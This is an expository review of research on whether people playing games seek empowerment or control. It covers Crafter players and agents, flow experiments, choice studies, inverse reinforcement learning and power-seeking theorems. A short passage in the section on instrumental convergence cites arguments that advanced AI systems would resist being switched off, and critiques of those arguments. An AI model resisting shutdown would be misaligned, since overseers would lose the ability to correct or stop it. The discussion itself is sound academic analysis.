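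The correlation is not necessarily all an artefact, because a player needs predictable results as well as many states to reach a high total. To find out how much predictability adds, researchers could compare players by average empowerment, or match players who visited the same number of states. They could also shuffle the recorded results among the actions within each state. If empowerment still predicted achievements just as well after the shuffling, the number of states would explain most of the correlation. Lidayan and colleagues have made their recordings and code public, so others could run these checks.

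Lidayan and colleagues acknowledge that their measures depend on how they describe the game's states, and that people may simplify the game in better ways. They also caution that their sample is too small to draw broad conclusions about other people or settings.

### Agents with known objectives

The researchers trained 13 copies each of three kinds of agent. Reward agents earned points for achievements under almost the same rules as in Hafner's game. NovelD agents earned an intrinsic reward for reaching the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar situations, which is a way of seeking information gain. APT agents earned an intrinsic reward for spreading their experience over varied states, which is a way of seeking entropy. A fourth kind of agent acted at random. Each trained agent took a million steps, about 370 times the number of actions the average adult took.

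The Reward agents matched the adults and beat the children on average achievements per episode. The agents with intrinsic rewards scored below the adults on all five exploration measures. NovelD agents did about as well as the children except in covering the map, and APT agents did worse than the children on everything but breadth.

Lidayan and colleagues take this as a sign that people have more effective intrinsic motivation than these agents. But people also know more than the agents do. The researchers gave the agents labels for the objects on the screen instead of raw images, but an agent can't learn from a label alone that trees give wood or that pickaxes break stone. And if similar success were evidence of similar motives, the agents that pursued the hidden score would be the closest match to the adults.

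The agents' objectives are known, and someone guessing them from the study's measurements alone would have gotten some wrong. APT agents pursued entropy but had the lowest entropy of the trained agents. The researchers think this happened because APT responded to every detail of its input, while they measured entropy over simplified states. NovelD agents, which sought novelty, had higher empowerment than the children. High empowerment therefore doesn't show what an agent or a child is pursuing.

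No agent in the study sought empowerment, because calculating it at this scale was too demanding. Ji and colleagues have since trained an agent to seek it in Craftax-Classic, a faster version of the same game. To estimate the empowerment of a state, one program learns as many distinguishable ways of acting from there, or "skills", as it can. A second program then learns to reach states where many skills are available. After a billion steps, the agent reached seven or eight of the 22 achievements per run without any outside reward. The best previous agent that explored without outside reward reached about 5.5. Hafner's human experts averaged 14.3 points per episode, or roughly 14 achievements.

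Ji and colleagues' agent gathered materials, made tools, avoided or killed monsters, and early in its training built a kind of house out of plants and tables. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but didn't learn the more complex crafting. According to Lidayan and colleagues, making tools doesn't help with survival in Crafter, so the human players who made them were probably doing more than trying not to die. A wish for control would explain this, but so would curiosity or a habit from Minecraft.

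The new agent shows that seeking control can produce some of what people do in this game. But Ji and colleagues didn't compare its play with recordings of people, so we don't yet know whether it plays more like people than a NovelD or Reward agent does. The new agent also calculates empowerment over the inventory, so achievements and control again overlap by design.

### Children who named their goals

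Some players talked to themselves, and the researchers transcribed the recordings of those who had agreed to it. Children spoke about 16 words a minute and adults about 8. The researchers then used a language model, gpt-3.5-turbo, to identify remarks that expressed a goal, such as "I need to mine some stuff", or a question. They analysed only the 10 children and 12 adults who made at least five remarks.

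On average, 21% of the children's remarks expressed a goal, compared with 10% of the adults'. Children who voiced goals more often also reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80. No such relationship appeared for questions or among the adults. With only ten children, the correlation's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.95, and the researchers didn't adjust for the number of relationships they examined. A related finding, that children who talked more had higher empowerment, was statistically significant in the preprint but not in the published version.

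Lidayan and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and want to repeat it with a larger group. They note that stating a goal may help a child explore, but that children who are more eager to explore may also talk more about their goals. If the finding holds, it suggests that children may also explore to reach goals they set themselves. A child who says she wants some stone may want the stone itself rather than control in general.

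The model counted a broad range of statements as goals, though. In one example from the preprint's appendix, it counted a player's remark that "maybe i should just figure out what happens when i die". This sounds more like curiosity, and a player who wanted to keep control would have good reason not to try it.

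## Experiments that vary control and payoff, and what players report

When players choose what to do, actions that give them control usually bring other benefits too. In *Little Alchemy 2*, players who made the human element gained options but also the prospect of many new elements, and people who made a pickaxe in Crafter gained both control and an achievement. An experimenter can separate control from these benefits by changing how much control a game offers while keeping the expected payoff the same. If people value control in itself, they should still prefer the version with more of it. A harder test is to make that version pay less money and see whether people still choose it.

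Few experiments run either test in anything like a game. In those that come close, people sometimes become more absorbed in tasks that pay less, and sometimes pay to make a decision themselves. However, the researchers often vary something other than empowerment, and a change in the scoring rule can still greatly change how people play.

### Flow and the tile game

Melnikoff, Carlson and Stillman (2022), in *A computational theory of the subjective experience of flow*, propose that flow, or absorption in an activity, increases with the mutual information between means and ends:

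I(M; E) = H(E) − H(E | M).

E is the outcome of pursuing a goal, such as whether a darts player wins a prize. M is the state the player brings about to reach the goal, such as whether the dart hits the bullseye. I(M; E) is high when the outcome is uncertain beforehand and M determines it. The idea comes partly from empowerment, but M is the result of an action (the dart hitting or missing), not the action itself (the throw).

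Most of their experiments use a simple computer game. A grey tile appears, and the player tries to press the spacebar before it vanishes. If she succeeds, the tile changes colour. A hit and a miss carry different chances of a ten-cent jackpot, and the researchers tell her the odds.

Suppose she hits half the tiles, and a jackpot follows 90% of her hits and 10% of her misses. Jackpots then come on 50% of trials, so her uncertainty about the jackpot is 1 bit before each trial. Knowing whether she hit the tile reduces it to 0.47 bits, so I(M; E) is 0.53 bits. If she hits 80% of the tiles and the jackpot odds after a hit or miss stay the same, jackpots come on 74% of trials. Her uncertainty is then 0.83 bits before each trial and still 0.47 once she knows whether she hit, so I(M; E) drops to 0.36 bits, even though her average payoff rises from 5 cents a trial to 7.4. If she hits only 20%, I(M;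 E) is again 0.36 bits, but her average payoff is 2.6 cents.

In the first two experiments, each person played two versions of the game for 50 trials each, with randomly chosen hit rates and odds, so the payoff varied independently of I(M; E). After each version, players rated how immersive, engaging, engrossing and addictive it was on a nine-point scale. Their ratings rose with I(M; E) in both experiments, and I(M; E) had no relationship with earnings that could explain this.

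The researchers also fitted a smooth curve to the ratings. The flow it predicted for each combination of hit rate and odds had a correlation of 0.88 with I(M; E). The curve averages out differences between people, so this doesn't mean that I(M; E) accounts for most of those differences. From pilot data, they had expected a correlation of about 0.2 for individual ratings.

| Experiment | People | Comparison | Average payoff | Reported flow |
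|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | Tile games with different odds | Varied independently of I(M; E) | Rose with I(M; E) |
| 2 | 249 | Tile games with different odds | Varied independently of I(M; E) | Rose with I(M; E) |
| 3 | 236 or 244 (the paper gives both) | Three penalties for a miss | 4, 4.5 or 5 cents a trial | Highest at 4.5 cents |
| 4 | 941 | Playing or watching the tile game | Varied, with one-cent jackpots | Rose with the information only for players |
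| 5 | 397 | Two traditional hand games | 0.67 or 1 cent a round | Higher in the game that paid less |

Flow is a feeling that people report, so it doesn't directly show what they would choose. The second experiment came closer to measuring choice by asking which version people would rather play again, and they tended to pick the one with the higher I(M; E). But this was a single question at the end, and it doesn't show what players were trying to achieve with each key press. Their enjoyment ratings did not rise significantly. When Melnikoff and colleagues repeated their analyses with different exclusions and settings, the effects on flow were among the most reliable, while those on enjoyment depended more on how they processed the data.

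### More absorbing, but not more control

Another possible explanation for the results of the first two experiments is that players were absorbed because more money depended on their performance. A hit is worth more when jackpots depend heavily on hits. If the odds of a jackpot are 90% after a hit and 10% after a miss, a hit is worth eight cents more than a miss on average, compared with only two cents more when the odds are 60% and 40%.

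The third experiment tested this with three versions in which players hit half the tiles and every hit earned ten cents. A miss cost nothing in the neutral version and two cents in the punishing version. In the mixed version, a miss cost nothing or two cents at random, and the tile's colour showed which. Everyone played the mixed version and one of the other two.

| Version | Result of a miss | Average payoff per trial | I(M; E) | One-step empowerment |
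|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Nothing | 5 cents | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| Mixed | Nothing or a two-cent loss | 4.5 cents | 1.5 bits | 0.32 bits |
| Punishing | A two-cent loss | 4 cents | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |

Players reported the most flow in the mixed version and equal flow in the other two. The difference was about 0.3 points, if the coefficients are on the nine-point scale. Money can't easily explain the difference, because the mixed version was between the other two in both average payoff and the extra value of a hit.

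Control can't explain it either. Melnikoff and colleagues don't calculate empowerment for these games, but it can be calculated from the rules. Players had almost no influence over which tiles they hit. On some trials the tile vanished after a quarter of a second, too fast for nearly anyone, and on others it stayed for three quarters of a second, which is easy. A player's only real choice was whether to press at all. Pressing won a jackpot half the time and not pressing never did, which gives an empowerment of 0.32 bits. The random penalty in the mixed version adds half a bit to I(M; E) but nothing to empowerment, because players can't influence the penalty.

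The players didn't know about the timing and probably felt that they were just quick enough on some trials and slightly too slow on others. But even a player who believed she decided every hit and miss would have had 1 bit of control in all three versions. The researchers also asked players how much control they felt, and the answers didn't follow the same pattern as flow.

I(M; E) and empowerment can move in opposite directions. If every tile in the neutral version were easy to hit, pressing would always win and empowerment would rise to a full bit. But for someone who kept pressing, I(M; E) would fall to zero, because the jackpot would no longer be in doubt. Melnikoff and colleagues give slot machines as an example of high I(M; E), because the symbols on the reels determine a payout that is very uncertain beforehand. Players have hardly any control over the result, so the researchers' theory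 explains better than empowerment does why people find slot machines absorbing.

The fifth experiment used two existing games. In Rock, Paper, Scissors, a round can end in a win, a loss or a draw, so I(M; E) is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In Odds vs. Evens, each player shows one or two fingers, and one player wins if the total is odd and the other if it is even. With only two possible results, I(M; E) is 1 bit. Players faced a computer that chose at random. They earned three cents for a win, lost one cent for a loss and got nothing for a draw, so Rock, Paper, Scissors paid a third less per round on average. Players still rated it about 0.6 points higher for both flow and enjoyment.

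In this calculation, M is the player's hand and the computer's hand together. The player's own hand carries no information about the result, since each result is equally likely whatever she shows, so her empowerment over winning is zero in both games. She does control which hand she shows, and Rock, Paper, Scissors gives her three options instead of two. The games also differ in other ways, such as the possibility of a draw, so I(M; E) may not be the whole explanation.

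The fourth experiment gives more support to the idea that acting matters. Some people played the tile game, while others only watched and pressed a key to move on to the next trial. Flow rose with the information between tiles and jackpots for the players but not for the watchers. People therefore had to take part, or at least feel that they were causing the hits, and an unpredictable game was not enough on its own. The watchers also had less reason to pay attention, which could account for some of the difference.

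Melnikoff and colleagues suggest that flow steers people towards situations where they can learn how their actions lead to desired outcomes. If so, the experiments concern learning as much as control.

### A choice between rooms of slot machines

Mistry and Liljeholm (2016), in *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, came much closer to varying empowerment itself, and they recorded choices instead of feelings. They ran two experiments, each with 24 students who took part for course credit. The task imitated a casino with imaginary money, and the students knew from the start that they would receive none of it.

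Four slot machines gave out coloured tokens. Two of them gave a green token 70% of the time, the other two gave a blue token 70% of the time, and all four gave a red token the remaining 30%. Green and blue tokens were usually worth $2 and red ones $1, so all four machines paid $1.70 on average. The students first practised until they could estimate these probabilities accurately.

At the start of each block, a student chose between two rooms with two machines each, then played six times on the machines in the room she chose. Her choice of machine made no difference in a room with two of the same kind, but in a room with one of each, she could decide whether green or blue was likely. The researchers call this difference between the results of actions instrumental divergence. It was zero in the matched rooms and 0.7 bits in the mixed ones. Because the two kinds of machine are mirror images,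 0.7 bits is also the one-step empowerment of a mixed room.

When the payoffs were equal, the students preferred the mixed rooms. Their average preference was about one standard deviation above chance, which is a large effect. A taste for control predicts this result, and control brought no higher payoff at the moment of choice.

But the control could become valuable later. Every three to five blocks, the researchers changed what the colours were worth, always after the student had committed to a room. Suppose green stays at $2 while blue falls to $1 and red rises to $3. A green machine now pays $2.30 on average and a blue one $1.60. A student in a mixed room can switch to the green machine, while one with two blue machines is stuck. Even a student who cared only about imaginary money had reason to choose the mixed room in case the values changed. Earnings in the equal-payoff blocks were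 almost the same in both kinds of room ($10.84 and $10.72), so this choice made little difference, but the students may still have expected it to help. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker, or absent, if the values had never changed.

In some blocks the rooms had unequal payoffs, and the researchers interpret students' choices there as giving up money for control. They value a room at the average of its two machines, so a mixed room is worth $1.95 when the matched rooms are worth $2.30 and $1.60. But a student in a mixed room can stick to the green machine and also average $2.30, so choosing that room over the best matched room gives up no money. Someone who wanted only money would therefore be indifferent between a mixed room and the $2.30 room, but would strongly prefer the mixed room to the $1.60 one. The students' choices fit this pattern, with no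 significant preference in the first comparison and a strong one in the second.

The second experiment addressed another objection, that the students simply liked seeing three colours instead of two. In some rooms the students chose the machines themselves, and in others a computer alternated between them, which kept the variety but removed the choice. The students preferred a mixed room to a matched one more often when they could play in it themselves. When the computer ran the mixed room, they chose it no more often than chance. They also preferred playing for themselves to automatic play more strongly in mixed rooms than in matched ones, so they wanted a choice that made a difference. These effects were about half a standard deviation. As before, a wish to be ready for the next change in values would produce the same pattern.

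The test would be stronger if the experimenters kept the colours' values fixed and told people so. A mixed room would then offer more control over colour but no possible financial advantage.

### Paying to keep a decision

When keeping control loses people money, payoff is a less likely reason for keeping it. In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) gave people a simple choice task, not a game, that let them make a decision themselves or delegate it. Participants paid to control their own payoff more often than they should have if they had wanted only to maximise gains and minimise losses.

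Participants still tended to keep the decision after the researchers accounted for how good they thought they were. This check was needed because overconfident people may keep a decision purely to win more. Suppose a correct choice wins $10, and a person is right 60% of the time and her adviser 70%. She gives up $1 on average by keeping the decision, but she may keep it for the money if she wrongly believes she is right 80% of the time. The researchers also ruled out a lack of information as the explanation. The preference appeared both when people could gain money and when they could lose it.

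This is better evidence than the casino task that people will give up payoff for a kind of control. But that control is the right to decide, which differs from empowerment. In the example, the same options and outcomes are available whether the person or her adviser chooses. She might keep the decision because she enjoys choosing, wants credit for a good result or dislikes depending on someone else. None of these motives implies that a player would give up points to reach a position with more options.

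People sometimes prefer not to decide. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) notes that there is as much evidence that choice can be undesirable as there is that people value it, and that people routinely give up some control to leaders, employers and governments in return for economic security. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) uses a model in which delegating can leave a person better or worse off, because she gives up control but is also relieved of responsibility for the outcome. A study that only lets people keep or delegate a decision measures the balance between wanting control and wanting to avoid responsibility. A player who leaves a difficult choice to a teammate may still value control, but value freedom from blame more.

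### A scoring rule that players had to discover

Changing the scoring rule in the word game *Message Across* reversed how people played. Gomes, Dias and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Mediated Individual and Altruistic Behavior*, analysed 33 pairs of players. Each player had a four-letter word to complete and aimed for the highest score. Letters slid towards the players along three lanes, and a player could take a letter for herself or give it to her partner. Each player had four such actions per level.

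Every pair played seven levels under each of two rules. A player earned ten points for taking a letter she needed under one rule, and for giving away a letter her partner needed under the other. Players had to work out from their scores which rule applied, because the researchers didn't tell them.

Players took an average of 3.64 letters per level, out of a possible four, when the game rewarded taking, and apparently about 0.58 when it rewarded giving. (The paper prints the second figure as −0.58, but a count can't be negative.) The share of actions in which players took a letter fell from 91% to about 15%.

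Giving or taking a letter had the same effect on the letters and words under both rules, so players had the same options and the same control over the words. Empowerment calculated without the score therefore can't explain the difference, whereas task reward predicts it. The result counts against the idea that people at play pay little attention to points, but the situation favoured points because players had a score to maximise and little else to do. The study also had no scored comparison with a neutral rule, so it doesn't show what players would have done without an incentive.

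The rule also changed what players reported about their motives. Gomes and colleagues asked whom they had focused on, using a seven-point scale from "Me" to "The other player". With the midpoint at zero, the average answer was −1.76 when the game rewarded taking and 1.12 when it rewarded giving. A player who gives letters away to win points has to watch what her partner needs, so she could truthfully say she focused on her partner while caring only about her own score. The answers therefore don't show that players became more generous.

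### The same players under different incentives

Incentives seem to have a weaker effect in a study of two commercial games. In *Change is Hard*, Chen, Bisberg and colleagues (2026) followed 4,830 people who had each played at least 50 ranked matches of both *League of Legends* and *Teamfight Tactics*. The same players faced different incentives in each game, but this was not an experiment, since nobody assigned people to a game.

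In *League of Legends*, two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Players choose a character before the match and can't change it, so practice with a few characters helps. In *Teamfight Tactics*, eight players each assemble a team from units that the game offers at random, so it helps to be able to change plans. The researchers gave each player a flexibility score for each game. For *League of Legends*, they sorted characters into 21 play styles, then calculated

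flexibility = 1 − average over all styles of (share of the favourite style − share of that style).

Because the shares add up to 1, the average gap is the favourite style's share minus 1/21, so the score depends only on how often a player uses her favourite style. Someone who uses it in half her matches scores 0.55, whether she spends the other half on one other style or on twenty.

As the researchers expected, more flexible players won slightly less often in *League of Legends* and more often in *Teamfight Tactics*. If players cared only about winning, they should have specialised in *League of Legends* and varied their play in *Teamfight Tactics*. But people who were flexible in one game tended to be flexible in the other. In the best statistical model of flexibility in *Teamfight Tactics*, flexibility in *League of Legends* was the fourth most useful predictor and success at *Teamfight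 Tactics* was the eleventh. Players in the top 1% adapted more to the game they specialised in, but they too kept some of their usual habits.

Chen and colleagues conclude that individual preferences may predict behaviour across games better than incentives do, but the incentives they measured were small. Judging by its other coefficients, their model seems to express win rates as fractions. If so, going from no flexibility to the maximum would lower a player's win rate by only about 0.9 percentage points in *League of Legends* and raise it by about 3.5 percentage points in *Teamfight Tactics*. These figures probably understate the benefit of adapting, because a player who improves soon meets stronger opponents and her win rate returns towards 50%. Even so, a player would have trouble noticing such a difference, whereas players of *Message Across* saw ten points appear after the right action.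 The two studies are compatible if incentives change play mainly when they are large and visible.

The players may also be atypical, since people who play both games seriously could be unusually consistent, as the researchers acknowledge. The study didn't ask anyone about their motives, but its results still bear on attempts to infer motives from play. A person who likes variety will try many characters and produce high input entropy in any game, and perhaps high realised empowerment too. A researcher who looked at only one game could mistake this long-standing habit for a response to the options that game offers.

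### Levels with more and less empowerment

If players wanted as much control as possible, they should enjoy levels that give them more of it. Guckelsberger, Salge and colleagues tested this in *Predicting Player Experience without the Player* (2017) with *RoboRunner*, a game they built for the purpose. A robot drives to the right at constant speed, and the player can only make it jump over gaps. The player has two options while the robot is on the ground, to jump or not, and none while it is in the air.

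The researchers used an algorithm to generate many levels and a simple artificial player to find the positions a person could reach. For each position, they calculated the one-step empowerment the player could expect next, then averaged these values over the level. They chose levels with an average of 0.65 for the low condition and 0.85 for the high one. Levels below 0.65 were almost unplayable, and those above 0.95 had hardly any gaps. The low-empowerment levels had shorter platforms and more gaps, so the player spent more time in the air and had less room for error.

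Eight people, most of them from university games programmes, thought aloud as they played a practice level and then two others, one with more empowerment than the other. Most said afterwards that they had enjoyed the low-empowerment level more. They found it harder, concentrated more and felt more involved, though some also became tense or angry when they kept falling into the same gap. Almost all said they felt more passive in the high-empowerment level, and one complained of long platforms "where you're just not jumping".

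This result comes from eight players and one very simple game, so it is only a reason to doubt that players generally prefer empowerment. The conditions also differed in difficulty, so the players may have preferred the challenge despite having less control. Guckelsberger and colleagues don't know whether the effect would go in the same direction in other games. They cite an experiment by Klimmt, Hartmann and Frey (2007) that links enjoyment to the feeling of influencing the game world, but only when players' actions unexpectedly failed. Failing controls may well make a game less enjoyable even if extra options don't improve it.

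The result fits the flow experiments better than it fits empowerment. On a long platform, the player can jump whenever she likes and will survive whether or not she does, while on a short one her next jump determines whether she falls. Most players wanted their jumps to matter, though one jumped repeatedly on a long stretch "for fun", which looks like enjoyment of control for its own sake.

People who prefer a level with little control may still try to keep what control they have while playing it. One player said you shouldn't always jump at the earliest opportunity, because a wrong choice would land you where your only remaining jump led into a hole. An agent that sought empowerment a few steps ahead would also avoid that landing spot, but so would one whose only goal was to reach the end.

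## What a better fit can say about players' motives

A *RoboRunner* player who avoids a bad landing spot may only want to finish the level. A model based on empowerment could therefore predict her play better than one based on the score, even if she had no interest in control.

### Predicting, computing and valuing

Saying that players seek empowerment can mean that empowerment predicts what they do, that they compute something like it, or that they value control for its own sake, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

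To support the claim about prediction, researchers have to show that an empowerment model predicts choices it wasn't fitted to, and does so better than serious rival models. They don't have to show what players were thinking when they made those choices.

The claim that players compute something like empowerment requires evidence that their choices follow the details of the formula. Suppose a hall has four exits, and each exit takes the player to the room she chose 70% of the time and to each of the other three rooms 10% of the time. This hall offers 0.64 bits of empowerment, compared with 2 bits if the exits were reliable. A player who computes something like empowerment should much prefer a hall with four reliable exits, while a player who just counts doors should like both halls equally.

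To support the claim that players value control for its own sake, researchers have to find players who choose control when it can't bring them anything else they want. This is the hardest evidence to get, because control is useful for so many things.

One of these claims can be true of a person without the others being true. Othello players who count their available moves are computing a rough version of empowerment, but they may do it only to win. Someone who hates being a passenger in a car values control but probably isn't computing empowerment.

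### Two doors

Suppose a player chooses between two doors in game after game. Door A gives 10 points and ends the game. Door B gives 8 points and leads to a hall with four rooms. She can enter any of them, so the hall offers 2 bits of empowerment. She takes door B 70% of the time.

Researchers often describe such choices with a softmax model, in which a player usually picks the option she values more but sometimes picks the other:

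P(B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of B − value of A))).

The sensitivity β sets how consistently she follows her values. If she cares only about immediate points, B is worth two points less than A, and with a sensitivity of 1 she would take B 12% of the time. Lower sensitivity makes her choices more random, which moves the figure toward 50% but never above it. A softmax model based only on immediate points therefore can't produce 70% at any sensitivity.

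With a sensitivity of 1, a 70% share means B is worth ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or about 0.85 points, more to the player than A. Since B gives two fewer points, something else about it must be worth about 2.85 points to her. These explanations all fit equally well: a bonus of 1.42 points per bit of empowerment, an expectation of finding 2.85 more points behind door B, a bonus of one point per bit combined with 0.85 expected points, or a wish to keep playing worth 2.85 points (since door A ends the game).

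More data of the same kind wouldn't help distinguish between these explanations. Even a million games would only give a very precise estimate of the 70%. The figure of 1.42 also depends on the assumed sensitivity of 1. With a sensitivity of 2, the bonus would be 1.21 points per bit, and with a sensitivity of 0.5, it would be 1.85.

A researcher who compared empowerment only with immediate points would find that empowerment fit players' choices much better. The success-only model of *Little Alchemy 2* is a similarly weak comparison, because it accounts only for the next attempt.

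### Many rewards fit the same choices

Working out what someone wants from what she does is called reward inference, or inverse reinforcement learning. In an early paper on the problem, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There are usually many. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three reasons for this:

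- If every action brings the same reward, every way of behaving is optimal, including the one the researcher observed.
- Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which behaviour is best.
- Two quite different reward functions can recommend the same behaviour in the situations that the researcher happened to observe.

People don't always choose the best option, and their inconsistency is informative. A player who takes B 70% of the time reveals more about the strength of her preference than one who always takes it. But this isn't enough to identify what she wants. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that for a softmax player of this kind, any assumption about the value of future states is consistent with the observed choices, as long as the immediate rewards are adjusted to match:

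reward(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

Here π(a | s) is how often the player takes action a in state s, and v is the value she places on each state, counting everything that follows. The discount factor γ sets how much the future matters to her, and λ, which is 1 divided by the sensitivity β, sets how random her choices are.

For the two doors, set λ and γ to 1 and let the end of the game be worth nothing. Subtracting the formula for A from the formula for B gives

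reward(B) − reward(A) = 0.85 − v(hall).

If the hall is worth nothing to her, opening B must itself be worth 0.85 points more to her than opening A. If the hall is worth 2.85 points, opening B must be worth 2 points less, which matches the points on the doors. So if points are all she gets from opening a door, v(hall) is 2.85. But that single number doesn't show whether she values the hall for its four exits or for something she hopes to find in the rooms.

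Games with more states have more unknown rewards. A game with 100 states and five actions per state has 500 possible rewards. Since the shares of the five actions in a state add up to 100%, a complete record of play supplies only 400 independent numbers. That leaves one free value per state, or 100 in total. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that several reward functions typically remain consistent with the data, even with infinite data.

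Many methods still get a single answer by making an assumption that is easy to overlook. Cao and colleagues point out that one popular family tacitly treats the player as short-sighted. Applied to the two doors, such a method would assign 0.85 more points to opening door B itself than to opening door A. It would then predict that the player would still choose B 70% of the time if someone bricked up the hall behind it.

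### Watching the same player under different rules

Observing a player in more than one situation can reduce the ambiguity. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that a single task can never identify what a person wants, but that if two reward functions lead to the same best behaviour in every possible task, they can differ only by a constant. Adding the same number of points to every state does not change which behaviour is best.

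Cao and colleagues show that observing choices in two situations is often enough to determine players' rewards up to a constant. This works if two softmax players have the same rewards but differ in how much they care about the future, or face sufficiently different rules.

Empowerment makes this remedy harder to use. The theorem assumes that the rewards stay the same while the rules change, but empowerment is calculated from the rules. If a researcher locks two of the four rooms to see what the player does, the hall's empowerment drops from 2 bits to 1. For a player who values control, the experiment has changed the reward along with the rules. Varying how much future rewards matter avoids this problem, at least if empowerment is still measured over the same horizon.

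Even a perfectly recovered reward function wouldn't identify the player's motive. It might show that she is willing to give up 2.85 points to stand in that hall, with no further reward to come, but she might value the hall for its exits or for its music. To find out, the researcher would have to compare halls that differ only in how much control they offer.

### Options are useful for almost any goal

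The two-door problem matters more because players may often have other reasons to keep their options open. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved that under certain conditions most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. The player in their theory wants only what her reward function rewards and places no value on the options themselves.

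For example, in the two-door choice, suppose players don't care about points but each has a favourite among the five possible endings, one behind door A and four behind door B. If each ending is equally likely to be a player's favourite, 80% of these players would choose door B, the door with more options. Yet each of them wants only one particular ending and wouldn't mind if the others were ruled out.

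Turner and colleagues define power as the reward a player could get from a state by playing perfectly, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every place gives a random reward between 0 and 1, a player stuck in one place gets 1/2 on average, one who can settle in the better of two gets 2/3, and one who can choose the best of four gets 4/5. Extra options raise this kind of power, but each adds less than the one before.

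Their main proofs take any reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, so they don't need to assume that rewards are random. When one part of the world contains a copy of another part plus something more, every arrangement that favours the smaller part has a matching arrangement that favours the larger one, so at most half of the arrangements favour the smaller part. In Pac-Man, a dead player stays on the "game over" screen forever, while a living one can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

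This result helps explain why empowerment-seeking agents can look as if they understand the aim of a game. It also means that a player who keeps her options open gives little evidence of what she wants, because players with many different goals would do the same.

Power in this sense differs slightly from empowerment. Suppose a player walks through one of two corridors and then enters one of two rooms. In one version of the game, each corridor leads to both rooms. In another, each corridor leads to a different room. In both versions, she has 1 bit of empowerment over her position after one step and after two. But she can choose the corridor and the room independently only in the first version. Turner and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to argue that empowerment misses part of a player's control. They add that counting whole routes instead of end points could probably fix this.

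Their theory also contains a case in which the two motives lead to different moves. One move leaves three endings within reach, and another leads more directly to two of those three. An agent whose favourite ending is chosen at random makes the first move only a third of the time, when its favourite is the ending it can't reach by the second. Otherwise, it takes the more direct route. A person who took the longer route even when the shorter one led to the ending she wanted would be showing an interest in options that her goal doesn't explain.

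### How far the theorem reaches

The original theorem covers perfect players in finite worlds that they can see completely, but people rarely play perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of the outcomes, so perfect play is not essential.

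The theorem's way of counting goals is more questionable. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) criticises it in the context of AI risk, where researchers have used the theorem to argue that advanced AI systems would resist being switched off. He objects that an agent maximises its own values, not shuffled versions of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her instead. Most ways of shuffling that person's values would favour a crime, but it doesn't follow that they nearly committed one. Turner and colleagues themselves note that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others in practice.

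The same objection applies to players. The 80% figure assumes that all five endings are equally likely to be a player's favourite. If door A leads to a treasure chamber and door B leads to four broom cupboards, hardly any players will prefer a cupboard.

Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the state in which an agent is shut down with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. The theorem implies that most reward functions would favour going there. If that is right, the danger is easy to avoid, but if a sensible agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike, counting states is a poor guide to behaviour. Empowerment has a similar weakness. A game designer could offer 6.6 bits of empowerment by putting a hundred rooms behind a door, identical except for numbers that the player can read, but few people would give up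 many points for that.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of the claim. He considers agents with randomly generated goals who choose between two positions. If one position allows everything the other allows and something more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose it. But real choices usually involve trade-offs, so this condition seldom holds. The choice between the two doors doesn't meet it either, because a player who takes door B gives up the ending behind door A.

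Tarsney shows that an agent may accept a loss or a risk to reach a position with more options even if it values the options only as a means. A player who gives up two points for the hall may therefore want control only because they expect it to bring a larger gain later.

### The case for control as an end

Players can only invest in options if there is something left to gain. Someone who believes that people value control for its own sake can cite three results that points alone seem to explain poorly: *Little Alchemy 2* players kept going after empowering finds in a game without a score, people reported more flow in games that paid less, and participants gave up money to keep a decision for themselves.

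These results count against the view that players only want points, but it doesn't follow that empowerment explains them. Each result also has another explanation, so several other motives remain possible.

A person may also have learned to like options because they usually bring rewards. After years of games in which a bigger inventory helped her win, she may collect tools in a game where tools are useless. It is hard to tell whether she now values control for its own sake or is acting out of habit, but letting her play the useless-tools game for a long time could help. If she collects fewer tools as she learns that they don't help, her interest probably came from an expectation of reward. If she keeps collecting them, the reason could be either a taste for control or a stubborn habit. A new game with unfamiliar controls, where old habits don't apply, would then be more informative.

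### Learning, challenge and self-set goals

Curiosity is the most obvious alternative to control as a motive, and many researchers now describe it in terms of learning progress, or how quickly a person is improving at something. A learner guided by progress leaves tasks she has mastered and tasks at which she never improves, so she doesn't waste effort on pure noise, such as a television showing random pictures.

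In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) studied people who could choose freely among learning activities. They report evidence that people use both how well they are doing and how fast they are improving to decide what to do. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues let participants explore environments with learnable but noisy sequences of events. Participants were more likely to stay in an environment while they were making progress there. When they moved on, both the progress they expected to make and the novelty of the new environment influenced where they went.

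Learning and control tend to rise together while a player is still finding out how a game works, since she has to learn what a button does before she can use it. Once she has mastered the game, she keeps that control but stops learning. The panel with four lamps, for example, still gives her 2 bits of empowerment after a thousand presses, long after she has learned how it works. A player who wants control has a reason to stay near the panel, while one who wants to learn should get bored and leave.

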